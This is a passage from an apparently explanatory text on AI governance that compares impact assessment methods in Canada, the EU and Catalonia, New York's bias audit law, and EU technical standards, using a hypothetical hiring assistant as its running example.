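Tests of the assistant mostly inform the first row. The other rows depend on people's circumstances and on how the assessors define the affected population. Suppose the chat doesn't work with screen readers, and 60 of the 30,000 applicants are blind. If the assessors define the affected population as all applicants, 0.2% of them are exposed, which is low. If they define it as blind applicants, nearly all are exposed, which is very high. The method tells assessors to look at the people potentially exposed to the system, including vulnerable groups, but they still have to notice that blind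 applicants are such a group.

In the third phase, the assessors choose measures to prevent or reduce the harm, the organisation carries them out, and the assessors rate each right again to determine the residual risk. The reliability of this second rating depends on the evidence that the measures worked. If the vendor has retrained the ranking to stop it marking down parental leave, the assessors should ask for new test results before they lower any rating. The organisation then monitors the system and repeats the assessment when the technology or its surroundings change.

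### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire when they automate administrative decisions. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the final result. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, was updated in May 2026 and has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The last column shows invented scores for the hiring assistant, as if a department used it to recruit staff.

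| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If the department scores less than 80% of these, the raw score stands. If it scores 80% or more, it deducts 15%:

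current score = 0.85 × raw impact score

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) up to 100%. With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, the assistant's score stays at 90 (53%, Level III), but one more point lowers it to 76.5 (45%, Level II).

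A government directive attaches obligations to the level. Higher levels bring stricter rules on peer review and human involvement in decisions, among other things. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and offering people a way to challenge a decision. Only a new assessment can lower the level, even after the measures the directive requires are in place.

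The advantages are that every department answers the same questions, and that one that reaches Level III can't decide for itself that Level III obligations are excessive. Oddly, though, a system with the worst possible answer to all 20 questions about impact, and no points anywhere else, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and count as "moderate". It would probably pick up points elsewhere too, but the questions about data still carry more weight than those about what happens to people.

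Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, earn 62 of the other 67 points, and still get the full deduction. A department can also benefit from not knowing an answer. Under the instructions, it should then select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a mitigation question, but for a risk question it treats an unknown risk as the smallest one available. If the department didn't know the answers behind eight of the assistant's 90 points, it would score 82, or 49%, and reach Level II without any deduction.

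### Rating each right separately

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) rates the effect on each right separately and doesn't combine the ratings into a total. The law protects each right on its own, so a small effect on privacy doesn't make up for discrimination. In May 2026 the European Commission's research department issued a version of this method for scientists who apply for EU funding, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). It uses levels from low to very high, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. The note says that it is not official EU guidance, but it comes with a checklist that tells ethics reviewers to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

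For the hiring assistant, the ratings might look like this:

| Right | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The ranking marks down applicants who took parental leave | High | High |
| Data protection | The chat summary tells the recruiter about an illness that an applicant mentioned in confidence | Medium | Medium |
| Freedom of religion | The assistant offers an interview during Friday prayers | Low | Low |

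If the vendor shortens data retention, adds a privacy assessment and improves its audit trails, the mitigation score rises from 55 to 63 and the Canadian result drops from Level III to Level II, even though the ranking still penalizes people for taking parental leave. In Mantelero's table, the rating for data protection might fall to low while the rating for non-discrimination stays the same, so a manager can see that discrimination still needs to be fixed.

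However, the table doesn't oblige the manager to reduce the risk. The organisation chooses its own measures and decides how much residual risk is acceptable, whereas the Canadian impact level triggers a fixed list of requirements. A regulator could combine the two approaches by attaching set obligations to the worst rating that any right receives. A good rating for data protection could then no longer offset a bad one for discrimination, and the organisation couldn't avoid the obligations by arguing that the risk was acceptable.

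An assessor who doesn't combine the ratings into a total score must still weigh one right against another. In Mantelero's method, the assessor does this after rating every right, and may then accept an impact because a competing interest prevails. In one Catalan case, on a system that predicts which students will drop out, the assessors accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of the right to education. People dispute whether such values can be compared, but the assessors at least put the comparison in words that a student could challenge.

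*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) gives each right a numerical score based on severity and probability, and tries the method on a system called LoanLens. Scores make a long list of risks easier to sort, but when the levels express only an order, the ranking can depend on how they are numbered. If an assessor numbers the levels 1 to 4 and multiplies, a harm of high probability and high severity scores 3 × 3 = 9 and outranks one of medium probability and very high severity, which scores 2 × 4 = 8. If "very high" counts as 5 instead, the second harm scores 10 and outranks the first, though neither harm has changed. A matrix of verbal levels involves the same kind of choice, since somebody has to decide how to rate each combination.

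Verbal levels such as "likely" have no fixed meaning, so one assessor may call a 30% chance likely and another may call it only possible. As with the raters in the respect test, two teams could rate the hiring assistant independently and compare their tables. They could then investigate further the rights they rated differently.

Other well-known methods differ mainly in what they emphasise. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA begins with an analysis of whether the system needs a full assessment, and it makes engagement with affected people a separate component with its own plan. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment follows the principles of UNESCO's Recommendation, so it includes questions about sustainability, which a list of individual rights can easily leave out. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on running and documenting an assessment but lets the organisation set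 its own scales.

On 7 October 2026, APDCAT released free software that implements the Catalan model. Users go through six steps and give each affected right four ratings, and the program calculates the risk before and after mitigation (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program runs on the user's computer. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

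### Who must assess under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

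Recruitment software is high-risk under the Act, but an ordinary private logistics company that uses it does not have to assess its impact. A public hospital in Hamburg that bought the same software to hire porters would have to, although a wrongly rejected applicant loses as much in either case. The vendor and the logistics company could still assess it voluntarily.

A deployer that falls under Article 27 must describe:

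- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the kinds of people and groups that the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

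These questions cover most of what a system test leaves out. They don't include a scale, a scoring method or a level of risk at which the deployer must stop. The hospital could report a serious risk of discrimination and still deploy the system without violating Article 27.

The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update its answers when they no longer hold. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's. This saves work but could defeat the purpose of the assessment. If a hundred public employers adopted the provider's assessment, perhaps no one would examine who applies to each employer. After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and send it the completed form. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve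 the assessment before the system is used.

Many deployers will already have done a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the new assessment complements the old one where they overlap. The old one probably won't cover most of what the new one requires. Mantelero's 2026 note, as quoted by Rijo, finds that data protection assessments in practice give limited coverage to other rights, even though the law already requires more. An assessor who assesses the hiring assistant under data protection law will ask whether the company may store a record of an applicant's parental leave, but may never ask how that record affects the applicant's ranking.

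On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the structure of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to apply by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers must use it, and the Commission plans an online version.

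The duties apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than the law originally required. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to the high-risk rules partly to missing technical standards.

Most criticism of Article 27 concerns who takes part in the assessments. Mantelero (2024) notes that lawmakers dropped an earlier version's duty to involve affected people. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, objects to the narrow scope and the lack of binding public participation. The full report of the same title (Scott, 2025) calls for funding for participation, a way to challenge the results, and oversight before harm occurs. Funding matters because a rejected job applicant has little reason to spend hours on a public employer's questionnaire without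 pay.

ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, also wants assessments to cover collective and societal harms. An assessor who asks only how the assistant affects each applicant's rights could miss the problem of a million identical cover letters, since no single letter violates anyone's rights.

### What completed assessments changed

The most detailed evidence comes from the Catalan project, which applied the method to real systems in education, staff management, cancer treatment and care for older people. The assessment of the system that predicts student dropout led to several changes. The original plan gave students, teachers and mentors dashboards that marked each student green, yellow or red. After the discussions, only mentors could see individual predictions. Teachers could see only figures for their whole class, so that they wouldn't unconsciously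 stigmatise weaker students. The team removed the students' dashboards because a red mark might cause stress or anxiety. It also decided against using health data about special needs and disabilities.

Testing the model's accuracy would not have led to any of these substantial changes. The assessors also noticed that the model had no information about events such as the death of a close relative, and recommended that mentors look at each student's circumstances.

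According to AZOP, people with suitable expertise could finish a first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment quickly, in two or three three-hour meetings. But the four stages of review involved only experts: the organisation's own specialists, an outside expert on the method, specialists from the other participating organisations, and the organisation's specialists again. If students had been included, they might have agreed that a red mark would upset them, but they might also have objected that a mentor could now see a prediction about them that they couldn't see themselves.

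Expert review also left errors in place. In AZOP's version, yellow means a 20% to 60% probability of dropping out and red means a probability above 50%, so a student at 55% would be both. The organisers say they published the cases as participants wrote them, not as models of good practice, which makes the cases better evidence of what ordinary assessments will look like.

Systems that an assessment stopped are harder to find. Assessments may rarely stop a system, but many such cases would also be missing from the public record. Canadian departments publish the final version of their assessment, so a project that ended after the first version might leave no trace. According to AZOP's account, some Catalan cases in which the assessment had affected the design were left out for confidentiality reasons.

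The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts work on employment insurance claims gives a low raw score of 30, under an older version of the questionnaire, and Level I. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review, carry out a gender-based analysis or give notice of the system. According to the form, officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. This is a useful safeguard, but claimants who don't know that software is sorting the files have less reason to ask.

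### Whether they are paperwork

Sceptics regard impact assessments as forms that organisations fill in to justify decisions they have already made. Some evidence supports this. FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several EU countries, including Germany and Ireland, and found that many providers and deployers did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. People without this knowledge can still complete a form, and an authority that receives only the form may find it hard to tell whether the risks were properly assessed. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist strong and dangerous, although both organisations support assessments.

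In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero responds to the criticism that impact assessments are bureaucratic, but concedes that the result depends on the assessor's skill and judgement. The dropout system is the best evidence against that criticism, because its designers can point to features they removed. But it is only one case, and the project's participants had volunteered their systems and had help from the method's own experts. Neither will be true of a public employer that downloads the form the week before it starts using the hiring assistant.

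The other good evidence comes from Canada and concerns people outside the organisation. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum (2024) interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to find out how the immigration agency uses algorithmic systems and how these affect decisions about his clients. He can learn from an assessment that a system exists and what its owners said about it, even if the officials who wrote it considered it a chore. The World Privacy Forum also found that the officials responsible for the questionnaire have repeatedly revised its questions and scoring, which makes old and new scores hard to compare but suggests that they don't treat the form as finished.

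The lawyer depends on the assessment being published. Canada requires this, but Article 27 alone does not. If the Hamburg hospital sends its assessment only to the authority, an applicant whom the assistant rejected won't learn from it that the hospital had listed parental leave as a risk. The hospital could still publish the assessment, with the test results behind each rating, so that the applicant can check whether the hospital did what it promised.

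## Audits and technical standards

Even if the Hamburg hospital publishes its impact assessment, a rejected applicant can't examine how the ranking works to check whether the promises in the assessment were kept. An auditor may be able to, but how much to trust the auditor's report depends largely on what the auditor could see and who paid for the audit.

### Who audits, and with what access

The vendor's own staff have the best access to the hiring assistant. They can read its code, training data and logs, so they can find out whether the ranking marks down part-time work and, if so, why. But their managers want to sell the product, so an internal auditor needs to report to somebody outside the product team and have the authority to hold back a release.

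The logistics company can audit the assistant as the vendor's client. It knows whom its recruiters interviewed and hired, which the vendor usually doesn't. To learn much else, it needs a contract that gives it the vendor's test results, notice of every update, and an account for submitting invented applications. The company is independent of the vendor but has its own interest in the result, because after two years of using the assistant, it may not want written proof that it has been rejecting qualified women.

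An outside auditor can be more independent than either company if it didn't help build the assistant, has no stake in its success and gets the same fee whatever it finds. It still needs the two companies to hand over records, including applicants' sex and ethnic origin, and it may soften its findings in the hope of being hired again. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups who audit a system uninvited aren't paid by the company, but they can see only what any applicant or customer can.

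### Auditing a system or its management

In a system audit, the auditor runs the ranking on a batch of applications, or analyses its past results, and compares the outcome with a criterion such as a maximum gap between women and men. In a management audit, the auditor reads the vendor's procedures, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people followed the procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, provides criteria for management audits, covering the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI.

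As with capAI's process reviews, the vendor could pass a management audit with a bad product, for example by testing every update for bias but accepting a gap of 20 percentage points. The vendor could also fail the audit even if its ranking treats women and men equally today, because that may not last if nobody has a duty to test the next update.

Management audits are useful because a system audit goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. But a buyer shown an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should also ask for test results for the version they are about to use.

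### New York's impact ratio

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, through its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which has applied since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city department that enforces the law, explains that employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must renew the audit every year and post the results on its website.

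The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination, such as Black women:

impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest rate of any group

A group's rate is the share of its members that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median of all applicants.

Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets a job. Suppose the vendor also sells the assistant in New York, where 200 men and 200 women apply for a vacancy. If 110 men and 90 women score above the median, the rates are 55% and 45%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.82, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But if recruiters open only the top twenty files, and those belong to 15 men and five women, they see 7.5% of the men and 2.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

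Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose audit showed a ratio of 0.33 would comply by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The law's supporters expected publicity to lead employers to buy fairer tools, because applicants could avoid employers whose tools were biased.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven of the 391 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

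The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. Employers can also decide for themselves that their tool is outside the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

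Employers have so much discretion because the law covers a tool only if they rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same hiring assistant, and only one would need an audit. The other could avoid the audit by telling its recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among several, even if they still opened only the top twenty files.

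Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published results were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and its reason is not known outside the company.

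An employer may save money by withholding a bad audit. The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation a day would cost at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.5 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. Employers with good results had more reason to publish, so the 18 reports are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

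The city lets auditors leave a group out of their reports if it makes up less than 2% of the data, since its ratio would depend heavily on chance. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. An auditor could at least publish the raw numbers with a warning.

Limited access was another weakness. Most employers lease their tools, and the law places duties on employers but not on vendors. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. An auditor could therefore calculate that women's ratio is 0.7 but be unable to find out that part-time work is the cause.

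### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

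The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team checked the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law, since one company can account for several instances and the violations were only potential. Still, the gap suggests that the department's reviews missed many potential violations.

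The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Inspectors most need to find these employers. Until then, enforcement had relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software ranked them don't know they have a reason to complain.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department has committed to more proactive enforcement, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study may help to show those effects, but it doesn't address null compliance. A simple remedy would be to make every large employer state publicly whether and how it uses a hiring tool,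 so that inspectors would know which missing audits to ask about.

### An audit nobody invited

Global Witness didn't need Meta's permission to test Facebook's job advertisements in France. Women made up 93% of the audience for the preschool-teacher advertisement and 6% for the mechanic one. If equal numbers of women and men could have seen each advertisement, the impact ratio was about 0.08 for men on the preschool-teacher advertisement (7/93) and 0.06 for women on the mechanic one (6/94).

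The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Facebook in February 2025, and France's equality body did so in October. Napolitano notes that other investigators had found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, so a few odd advertisements probably don't explain the result.

Meta rejected the French decision. It had compared the way it finds interested people to a sports brand's choice to advertise in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone can pick up a sports magazine, but a man who wants to teach small children can't choose to see an ad that Facebook shows almost entirely to women.

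Still, Meta's argument points to a limit of outside audits. Global Witness could observe who saw the advertisements, but not who would have been interested if everyone had seen them. To find that out, an auditor would need Meta to show some job advertisements to women and men at random, and could then compare how many of each responded.

The hiring assistant would be harder to audit in this way. An outsider could submit pairs of invented applications, but would see only the invitations and rejections, and so couldn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the recruiters' decisions. Uninvited audits also happen only if somebody chooses to do them. Napolitano mentions the SCHUFA case on credit scoring, which reached the EU's Court of Justice only because a person denied credit challenged the decision.

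### How EU law uses standards

Unlike New York's law, the EU's AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers. Providers may choose another method, but they then have to show that it is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

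Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list the main standards in preparation. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | A question it bears on for the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Who approves an update, and on what evidence? |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Which harms to applicants has the vendor looked for? |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Do past hiring decisions suit the new vacancies? |
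| prEN 18283 | Bias | Which gaps between groups are acceptable? |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Can a recruiter understand the ranking and overrule it? |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | How often may the ranking be wrong? |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Can an applicant manipulate the ranking? |

Only the first of these, EN 18286, has legal effect so far. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how AI providers in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, so it is a standard for management audits. A vendor that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's article on quality management, but that presumption does not cover whether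 its ranking is fair.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a vendor a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The certificate may still help a vendor prepare, since the vendor will already have assigned responsibilities and written procedures.

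### The draft standard on bias

The draft standard prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026, comes closer to a test of the assistant itself. As Napolitano describes it, the provider has to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. The provider then chooses a metric for each risk, justifies it, and sets the tolerance before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

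One entry for the hiring assistant might look like this:

| Step | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Group at risk | Women, especially those who have worked part-time |
| Metric | The gap between women and men in the share of qualified applicants the ranking passes over |
| Justification | A qualified applicant who is passed over loses the chance of a job |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points |
| Result needed | Evidence that the gap is smaller than 5 points |

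A vendor should set the tolerance before testing, because one that has already seen a gap of 8 points could justify a tolerance of 10. It should also choose the metric in advance. The assistant in the example with blue and red shoes satisfied two of four definitions of fairness, so a vendor that tested all four could report only those two. An auditor should check dated records, because a vendor could still run private tests before it writes down the official tolerance.

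Under the last row, the provider has to show that the system is acceptable, and a test with only a few applicants will usually be too imprecise to show this. In New York, by contrast, an employer can comply whatever the result.

The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes, because the vendor doesn't hold the employer's records of interviews and hires. But a modest difference in the ranking can become a large one when recruiters open only twenty files, and applicants who give up during the chat never enter the ranking. The health-care algorithm also looked sound until researchers compared its scores with patients' actual health. A vendor could reduce the problem by contractually requiring its clients to report how many people from each group they interview.

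According to the German standards body DIN (2026), the draft's official scope includes bias that the provider and the deployer don't want, judged by their own specifications. Under this wording, if a manager wants mostly men as night dispatchers, a ranking that favours men isn't unwanted by the deployer. The manager would have a poor defence, because the scope also refers to the context of the AI Act and discrimination law applies whatever the specification says. Still, a definition of bias should not depend on what the provider and the deployer want.

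Testing for bias also requires data that privacy law protects. In 2026 the EU widened an exception for this purpose in a new Article 4a of the AI Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The employer may now process such data under the same conditions but has no obligation to.

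### New dates, and systems already on sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

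Delaying enforcement is easier to defend than enforcing the rules without standards, which would have left each vendor to guess what a national authority would accept. But applicants will go another 16 months without the protections that legislators promised them.

Systems already on the market get even more time. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off date may keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives the vendor a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. If authorities don't regard retraining the ranking on a new year's applications as a significant change, the assistant could stay outside the rules for years while its behaviour gradually changes.

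The regulation lets smaller companies submit shorter technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but it requires the same level of protection from everyone. Simpler procedures are sensible, because a vendor with ten employees doesn't need a compliance department. But a vendor's small size would be a bad reason to accept weaker tests, because being rejected by its software affects an applicant just as much.

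### Vendors that assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems will decide for themselves whether they comply. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the 2026 regulation provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as face recognition. The hiring assistant's vendor will therefore test its own product, judge the results and declare that the product meets the requirements. Napolitano objects that providers can even declare that a system isn't high-risk. A vendor might try this with a tool that only sorts applications by vacancy.

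Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the vendor has the best access to the system. They can also point out that the vendor has to document its reasoning, including any claim that the system isn't high-risk, and that authorities can ask to see it. Finally, they can argue that outside assessment isn't necessarily better. In New York, the auditors were independent, but employers chose them, paid them and could hide what they found.

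The first reply is true, but it supports giving outsiders more access as much as leaving them out. The second may be weaker in practice than on paper. According to the regulation, member states have been slow to set up their authorities, and documentation discourages carelessness only if a vendor expects somebody to read it. New York's department had the power to review employers and still found one problem where the Comptroller found 17.

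The third reply shows that a badly designed audit law doesn't work, but the remedies are fairly clear. A public authority could assign the auditor, the vendor could pay into a common fund, and the auditor could report directly to the authority. This would cost more than self-assessment and would be excessive for every small update, but it would be reasonable for the first version of a system that ranks tens of thousands of people, with spot checks afterwards.

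Applicants can do little to make up for weak inspection, because only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. As Napolitano points out, people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or how much bias it considers acceptable. A woman the assistant rejected could perhaps get an explanation of her own case, but she couldn't find out whether the vendor had decided to tolerate a gap of 5 points or 15.

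### Engineers and questions of value

Another objection is about who writes the standards. *Standardised bias?* notes that the Act's article on data sets out important principles about bias but leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. How large a gap to tolerate between women and men is a political question, and elected legislators have passed it to committees where technical experts do most of the work.

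The standards bodies can answer that the process is more open than this suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to the quality-management standard from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone with a stake in a draft can comment during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a national standards organisation.

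These opportunities come late for outsiders. Nannini and colleagues report that most of the drafts were still confidential in early 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC also decided that six of the most delayed drafts could be published after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without a later round of voting. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

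The draft on bias also leaves most of the value questions to the provider. The committee requires the provider to choose and justify a figure for how much inequality is acceptable in hiring, rather than setting one itself. This allows for differences between uses, since a tolerance that suits warehouse jobs may not suit access to medical care. But the provider has less of a mandate than the committee, and a commercial interest in a high tolerance. Legislators could set maximum tolerances for a few important uses, such as recruitment and credit, and leave the rest to the standard. Failing that, they could at least require providers to publish their figures.

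### What happens inside companies

Self-assessment also depends on whether a company's staff know how to do it and have the time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI in companies. It found that more practitioners know about responsible AI, more companies treat it as routine professional work, and toolkits, guidelines and documentation are more widely used.

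But practitioners often lack the training, expertise and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools are frequently too general for a particular product or stage of development. A bias toolkit might calculate a dozen fairness metrics for the hiring assistant without helping an engineer decide which one suits a warehouse vacancy, a choice prEN 18283 would require her to justify. Companies have also begun to involve users, data annotators and experts in the relevant field, though often with friction.

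Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so actual practice may be worse than what they describe. The evidence is also mostly Western. About 130 of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia, so they provide little evidence of how software companies in Asia would test their products.

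Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, and to write rules that companies can carry out. They also suggest using the prospect of regulation to get companies to build expertise, because managers prepare for rules they expect to be enforced. The EU's postponement could weaken that incentive. A vendor that had planned to hire somebody to test for bias before August 2026 can now wait until late 2027, or longer if its product is already on sale.

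## Which duties can be measured

Legislators could set a maximum gap between women and men because an inspector can measure that gap. Many people doubt that anyone could do the same for respect or dignity. When they object that a duty "can't be measured", they may mean any of four things:

- Nobody has built a measure yet. Rismani and colleagues, for example, found none for cultural or political harm to whole societies.
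- The available measures capture only a poor proxy, as when past hiring decisions stand in for how well people would do the job.
- There is a good metric but no agreed threshold, as with the hiring assistant's 39 kg of emissions a year.
- No measurement could settle the question, even in principle.

When someone calls a duty unmeasurable, it helps to ask why. A missing measure calls for research, a poor proxy for better evidence, and a missing threshold for a decision. Testers would be excused from trying only if the duty could not be measured even in principle. A vendor that tells a regulator its effect on inequality is unmeasurable may mean only that a two-year trial in 40 towns would be expensive.

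There are four common arguments that some duties cannot be measured even in principle: moral questions have no agreed answers, different values have no common unit, software has no duties, and measures tend to go wrong once people are rewarded for meeting them.

### No agreed right answers

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark of how ethical an AI system is. The paper began as a draft, and a journal published it in 2025. Its main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

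1. A benchmark scores a system by comparing its answers with correct ones.
2. In a benchmark of ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral facts that researchers can know.
3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any moral facts. Some think moral claims only express attitudes, and others think all such claims are false.
4. Researchers therefore can't assume that a benchmark measures how ethical a system is.

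The main example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A carmaker could score its software by how often it agrees with the majority. But a high score would show only that the software matches public opinion, which may be wrong.

This conclusion is weaker than "impossible", because LaCroix and Luccioni take no side on whether moral facts exist. Their separate argument for impossibility is that a system may meet an unlimited number of situations, so no test can include them all, and the rare ones may be the most harmful. Tests do have this limit. If 3,000 test conversations contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be 0.1%, which would mean 30 serious failures a year among 30,000 applicants. But trials of medicines have the same limit, and they still measure side effects.

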